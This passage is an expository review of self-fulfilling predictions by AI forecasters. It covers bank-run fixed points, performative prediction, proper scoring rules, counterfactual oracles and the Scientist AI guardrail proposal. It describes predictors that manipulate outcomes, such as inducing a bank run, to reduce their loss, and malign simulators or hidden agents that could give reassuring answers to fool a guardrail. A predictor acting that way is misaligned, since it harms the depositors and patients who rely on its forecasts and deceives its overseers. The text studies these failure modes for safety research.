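A nearly certain bank run is easier to predict than one that happens only occasionally. A predictor that uses its influence on depositors to minimise its loss will therefore predict a run. Across 100 such banks, this would reduce its total loss by about 21 bits and cause about 94 extra runs.

A better prior would not change this. The prior determines how the predictor models depositors, and this predictor already has *f* exactly right. A more accurate model even adds to the danger, since a predictor with no information about depositors could not exploit their reactions. Requiring the predictor to predict what actually happens doesn't help either, because each forecast correctly describes what follows it.

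*Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum* therefore separates this problem from malign hypotheses. Finnveden is not confident that acting on even an optimal predictor's forecasts would be safe, because the lowest loss might come from forecasts that lead people to make the world as predictable as possible. He notes that the world would be pretty predictable if everyone were dead. He distinguishes cases with one optimal forecast from cases with several. The bank example has only one, so optimal behaviour is fixed and simulators could change it only by making the prediction worse. If the real chance after an alarming forecast were 0.95 instead of 0.99, both fixed points would have a loss of 0.29 bits, so both would be optimal. One would then have to check whether every combination of optimal forecasts was acceptable, which doesn't require knowing anything about the predictor's prior.

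In both cases the problem comes from the task people set, but malign hypotheses can make it worse. When fixed points are equally accurate, agents who controlled the forecast could choose the run without losing accuracy.

### How training might select for influence

Abram Demski's story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) is about people who build a prediction machine and argue over whether it will make self-fulfilling prophecies. The answer depends largely on how training assigns credit for good results. Demski had in mind something close to gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, which repeatedly adjusts a network's parameters in the direction that would have reduced its loss.

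Gradient descent normally treats the outcome as given. When the predictor publishes 0.05, a run follows about one time in 20. Training raises the forecast after a run and lowers it by much less when there is no run. These adjustments balance, so the forecast stays at 0.05 on average. Training doesn't push it towards 0.99, where the loss is lower, because the adjustments ignore the forecast's effect on depositors. A predictor that started at 0.99 would stay there for the same reason, so the starting forecast determines which fixed point this kind of training reaches.

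Suppose a company releases 20 predictors in 20 cities and keeps the one with the lowest loss. It will probably keep one that announces runs, although nobody intended this and no gradient passed through the depositors' behaviour. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists four ways a predictor could come to influence outcomes, the first being such selection, along with competition between businesses. Second, a model might search through possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score, either because engineers designed it to or because it learned to. Third, a model that learned only from historical data, which it could not affect, might start using its influence once it had some. Fourth, developers may build powerful models by methods that don't rely on gradients.

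A predictor doesn't need a detailed model of itself for this to happen. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness* considers a predictor that models most of the world roughly, including itself, and adds detail only where this improves its forecasts. Its model might include "superpredictors", whose forecasts nearly always come true. If it classified itself as one, it would treat its own tentative forecast of a run as evidence that a run was coming.

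### Stable and optimal predictions

The usual name for this kind of feedback in machine learning comes from *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020). In one of the paper's examples, a bank thinks a borrower is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

"Performative Prediction" (Perdomo et al., 2020) distinguishes two standards. A prediction is performatively stable if no other prediction would have a lower loss on the outcomes that follow it, treating those outcomes as fixed. It is performatively optimal if no other prediction would have a lower loss even after counting how that other prediction would change the outcomes. In the bank-run example, 0.05 and 0.99 are both stable, but only 0.99 is optimal.

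An optimal prediction can even be inaccurate. Suppose that a forecast of 0.5 brings the standard interest rate, at which the chance of default is 0.7, and that higher forecasts bring higher rates:

chance of default = 0.7 + 0.2 × (*p* − 0.5)

The stable forecast is a 0.75 chance of default, which is exactly right once the borrower is paying the resulting interest rate. Its expected squared loss is 0.1875. A forecast of 0.833 raises the chance of default to only 0.767, so it is nearly 7 percentage points too high. Yet its expected loss is lower, at 0.183, because defaults have become more predictable. The numbers are invented, but the formula follows an example in Perdomo and colleagues.

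Companies usually deal with changing data by retraining their models. A lender who saw 70 per cent of borrowers default at the standard rate would forecast 0.7, then observe 0.74 and forecast that, then 0.748, then 0.7496. The forecasts converge to the stable value, 0.75. Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Let ε measure how strongly a change in the model shifts the data, let β limit how quickly the slope of the loss can change, and let γ be the least amount by which the loss curves upwards. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ, which is 0.2 for the lender. Retraining therefore converges to a unique stable point if ε is less than γ/β.

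If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 1 whenever the forecast is below one half and 0 otherwise, so retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever and no stable forecast exists. Such jumps are common because decision-makers often act when a prediction crosses a threshold, as *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) points out. The bank run also has a jump, so the theorem doesn't cover it, but retraining does settle there, at 0.05 if the first forecast is below one half and at 0.99 otherwise.

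Language models can face similar feedback when their training data include text that earlier models wrote. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) connects its results on retraining language models with research on performative prediction. It also mentions the worry about "model collapse", in which repeated training on generated text eliminates some kinds of text. This would be a particular problem if the stable point were used as a reference distribution, because a reference distribution is most needed for rare texts.

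### Why better scoring rules are not enough

A scoring rule is proper if an honest report gets the best expected score whenever forecasts don't affect outcomes. Logarithmic loss is one example. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023), Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues investigated whether any proper rule still rewards honesty when forecasts do affect outcomes. They count a report as honest if it is a fixed point, meaning it matches what the forecaster believes will happen after publishing it.

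They have their own example of a bank run, in which depositors react gradually:

*f*(*p*) = *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9)

The fixed points are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Honest forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 each have an expected logarithmic loss of about 0.47 bits. A forecast of 0.97 has an expected loss of only about 0.36 bits, even though the chance of a run is then about 0.94. Near a fixed point, a small exaggeration adds almost no loss through inaccuracy, because the loss is flat at the honest report. It also makes the outcome a little more predictable, which reduces the loss by more than the inaccuracy adds.

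Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if *f* is smooth and comes from a sufficiently varied random distribution, the chance that the best-scoring report is a fixed point is zero, leaving aside forecasts that give some outcome a probability of exactly 0 or 1. The best-scoring report can fail to be a fixed point even when the world dampens a forecast's influence and only one fixed point exists. They also simulated 948 random worlds with five possible outcomes, using a quadratic score, and found that the average straight-line distance between the best-scoring report and the true probabilities was 0.10.

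With only two outcomes and a known limit on the forecaster's influence, a suitable scoring rule can make the error as small as one likes. But any rule that does so must make the same mistake matter vastly more at some probabilities than at others. Suppose that moving the forecast by one percentage point moves the real chance by at most one point, and the permitted error is 0.01. Under one such rule, a mistake near a probability of 2/3 then matters roughly 130,000 times as much as the same mistake near 1/2. Where there are several fixed points, such a rule favours either the highest or the lowest, so the forecaster may still prefer the run.

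With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee an arbitrarily small error. When the forecaster's influence is small, the unavoidable error grows at least in proportion to it. A language model assigns probabilities to many thousands of possible next words, so adjusting its loss function alone cannot solve the problem in general.

### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Stuart Armstrong's counterfactual oracle gets no reward for influencing the world through its answers. A separate mechanism occasionally erases the oracle's answer before anyone sees it, and the oracle gets a score only on those occasions. Its best strategy is therefore to predict what will happen if nobody reads the answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents the design as two copies of the world, one in which people read the answer and one in which they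 don't. Only the copy in which nobody reads the answer affects the reward, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the other.

This gives a unique reference answer, the probability of *y* when somebody intervenes to keep the prediction secret, but that answer may be wrong once people read it. Suppose a bank is in trouble, and the chance of a run is 0.6 if no forecast appears. The oracle reports 0.6, depositors panic, and the chance becomes 0.99. Sometimes this kind of error is useful. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask about future risks want warnings that help prevent the predicted harm.

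Erasing answers also has practical drawbacks. If the mechanism erases one answer in 100, training takes about 100 times as many questions, and people have to manage without the erased answers. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) adds that somebody must be able to check the answer after an erasure. To score a forecast of whether a medical treatment will work, doctors have to try the treatment even though nobody has read the forecast. People also must not put the same question to a second oracle, because the first could anticipate this and predict a world in which people had read the second one's answer.

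*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a version that erases answers only in the model the system uses for planning. This avoids throwing away real answers, but the forecasts then depend on how well the model represents a world without the answers.

### Ignoring the effect or choosing a fixed point

Another remedy is for the predictor to report the present pattern of outcomes as if its output had no effect on them. Oesterheld and colleagues show that repeating this leads to fixed points under suitable conditions, and that the predictor never chooses among them for its own benefit. The early forecasts can be wrong, as when the lender forecast 0.7 and 74 per cent of borrowers defaulted. The final result also depends on history, so a newspaper that began during a panic could keep forecasting 0.99 indefinitely.

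People could instead find all the fixed points and choose one by a stated rule, such as the lowest chance of a run. This would select 0.05, and anybody could inspect the rule and object to it. But someone would have to know *f* well enough to find the fixed points. They would also have to decide which outcomes are preferable, so the reference distribution would contain a value judgement as well as a prior. If there are no fixed points, the rule also needs a fallback, such as choosing the forecast that comes closest to matching its own result.

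Hudson instead proposes requesting a separate forecast for each action that people might take in response. If a forecast affects the world only through that action, each of these forecasts has one correct answer. But the predictor may then give a false forecast to influence which action people choose. Suppose treatment A cures half of all patients and treatment B cures a quarter. If both forecasts are accurate, doctors choose A and the predictor's expected loss is 1 bit. If it forecasts that A cures only a fifth, doctors choose B, and its accurate forecast for B has an expected loss of 0.81 bits.

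Hudson therefore has two or more predictors compete, and scores each by how much it outperforms the average of the others. Steering doctors towards a more predictable treatment now helps all the predictors equally, so no predictor's score rises. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, the decision-maker takes the best action and all the forecasts for it are honest. The proof assumes that the predictors know the true probabilities, and the basic method gives them only a weak incentive to be honest about actions that nobody takes. The supporting experiments used a small artificial environment.

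### Training without a stake in the outcome

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) presents the most developed proposal, which combines several of these remedies. It describes the predictor at the centre of Scientist AI, a design meant to forecast the effects of actions without preferring any of them. The predictor learns to approximate the Bayesian posterior for a fixed dataset. Nothing in its training may reward or select a version of the predictor because of what happens when people use its answers, a condition Bengio and colleagues call consequence-invariant training. Under this condition, developers also may not choose between saved versions by measuring their errors after release.

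They also give a formal test, which relabels future events in a way that leaves the past and the prior unchanged, such as swapping heads and tails for every fair coin tossed after the predictor's release. To pass, training must treat a predictor and its relabelled counterpart alike, so it cannot favour a predictor for bringing about heads. The exact posterior passes. This protection covers only outcomes that can be swapped in this way, which excludes a calm month and a bank run.

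The predictor can still answer questions about its own influence. It treats a published forecast as an intervention, giving one probability of a bank run if the newspaper prints 0.05 and another if it prints 0.99. Each question has one answer, so the posterior doesn't have to be a fixed point. Ordinary program code around the predictor, which Bengio and colleagues call the scaffold, looks for a forecast that remains correct after publication. If there are several, it chooses by explicit rules that people can audit, such as taking the safest one.

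The scaffold also contains a guardrail, which withholds a forecast if the predictor estimates that publishing it would raise the odds of a specified harm too much. If the chance of a run is 0.05 without a published forecast, and publishing 0.99 would raise it to 0.99, the odds would increase by a factor of 1,881, so the guardrail would block the forecast.

### Separating claims from facts

Ordinary language models learn to continue text, including text by people who are mistaken, lying or pursuing goals. Bengio and colleagues want the training data to distinguish what someone said from what is true. For example, the Flat Earth Society's statement that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards would enter the data as "the Society stated this in 2025". Only direct measurements, program outputs and proven statements would enter as facts.

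When the predictor explains why somebody made a claim, it must consider the claim's truth as one possible cause. It learns in this way to assign probabilities to facts that nobody observed directly. A user could then ask whether a bank will fail, instead of what a journalist would write about it. For the document with the factors of RSA-2048, the successful multiplication would count as a fact, while the author's identity would remain a hidden cause whose probability still depended on the prior.

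One objection is that most data outside mathematics and science consist of claims, so the predictor might not learn what a question about facts means. Bengio and colleagues reply that a single fact can explain many claims by different people, in different languages, and is simpler than a separate explanation for each claim. They call this an assumption that experiments should test. They specify what the system that sorts the data must do, but have not built it.

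### The safety bound

Even if training never rewards influence, it could produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the odds of a chosen harm above a set limit, compared with publishing nothing. They bound the probability of getting one at any stage of training:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

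Suppose randomly initialised predictors are grouped into narrow bands by their loss. *R* is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band, and *C* is the largest factor by which training increases the dangerous fraction within a band. If *R* were 10^-12 and *C* were 1,000, the probability of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a billion. The proof only has to average over the bands, so the strength of this bound depends on whether *R* and *C* are small.

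The case for a small *R* is that serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. Bengio and colleagues imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that would have to misjudge 100 messages to each of 100 users to cause such harm. If 1 per cent of predictors made each mistake, and the mistakes were independent, only one predictor in 10^20,000 would make them all. They stress that the theorem doesn't assume independence. The case for a small *C* is that training gives no signal in favour of the dangerous predictors and could select them only through accidental correlations.

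The argument for *R* is weaker than this figure suggests. A single agent inside a predictor could produce all 10,000 mistakes in pursuit of one goal, as in Christiano's argument about the universal prior, so the mistakes need not be separate coincidences. Bengio and colleagues reply that even an internal agent must produce a rare pattern of errors. But the dispute is about whether such patterns are rare among predictors with a low loss. They acknowledge that the patterns might not be rare if harmful errors lie in directions that the loss hardly penalises. They also say that neither *R* nor *C* can be computed directly, and that experiments could refute a claim that *R* is small but could not establish it on their own.

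The bound is also meant for harms that need many errors or very large ones, but starting a bank run might take only one bad forecast and one misjudgement by the guardrail. And if 1,000 harmless-looking forecasts each raised the odds of a harm by 1 per cent, together they could multiply the odds by about 21,000. Bengio and colleagues therefore require a separate assumption that the guardrail would keep the total risk acceptable even with the exact posterior.

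### Objections and the choice of prior

Bengio and colleagues consider the worry that a capable system trained to reduce its errors will learn to control what it predicts. They answer that consequences observed after release never affect the current training run. Developers may add them to a larger dataset for a later run. This retraining could lead to a stable prediction without rewarding an optimal one. But if a company abandoned designs whose forecasts did badly in use, it would again be selecting for influence. The proposal forbids this, though a business might find the rule hard to follow.

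Another objection is that a network may contain information that its answers don't reveal. The design requires the predictor to support its answers with explicit statements, each with its own probability, so that people can check the reasoning. Bengio and colleagues accept that this doesn't expose information the network can't express in words. They rely on the claim that dangerous predictors are rare to address the possibility of a hidden agent that gives plausible explanations.

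Their guarantee does not cover honest errors caused by too little data or computing power, deliberate misuse, hostile queries, agents that people build on top of the predictor, or interactions between several predictors. It also does not cover cases where someone has engineered the prior or the data so that the posterior itself leads to harm. They ask for a neutral prior, such as one that favours causal models with short descriptions.

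A prior of that kind could contain malign hypotheses even if nobody put them there deliberately. Bengio and colleagues reply that if a malicious agent dominated the posterior, people could discover it by asking the predictor to explain the data. They add that the posterior would then assign more probability to the agent causing harm, so the guardrail would withhold more answers. This is plausible for an agent whose harmful effects already appear in the data. But simulators who had predicted everything correctly so far could also supply reassuring answers to questions about harm. A predictor that matched the resulting posterior perfectly would have zero loss, and it could count as safe because the safety bound measures harm by that same posterior.
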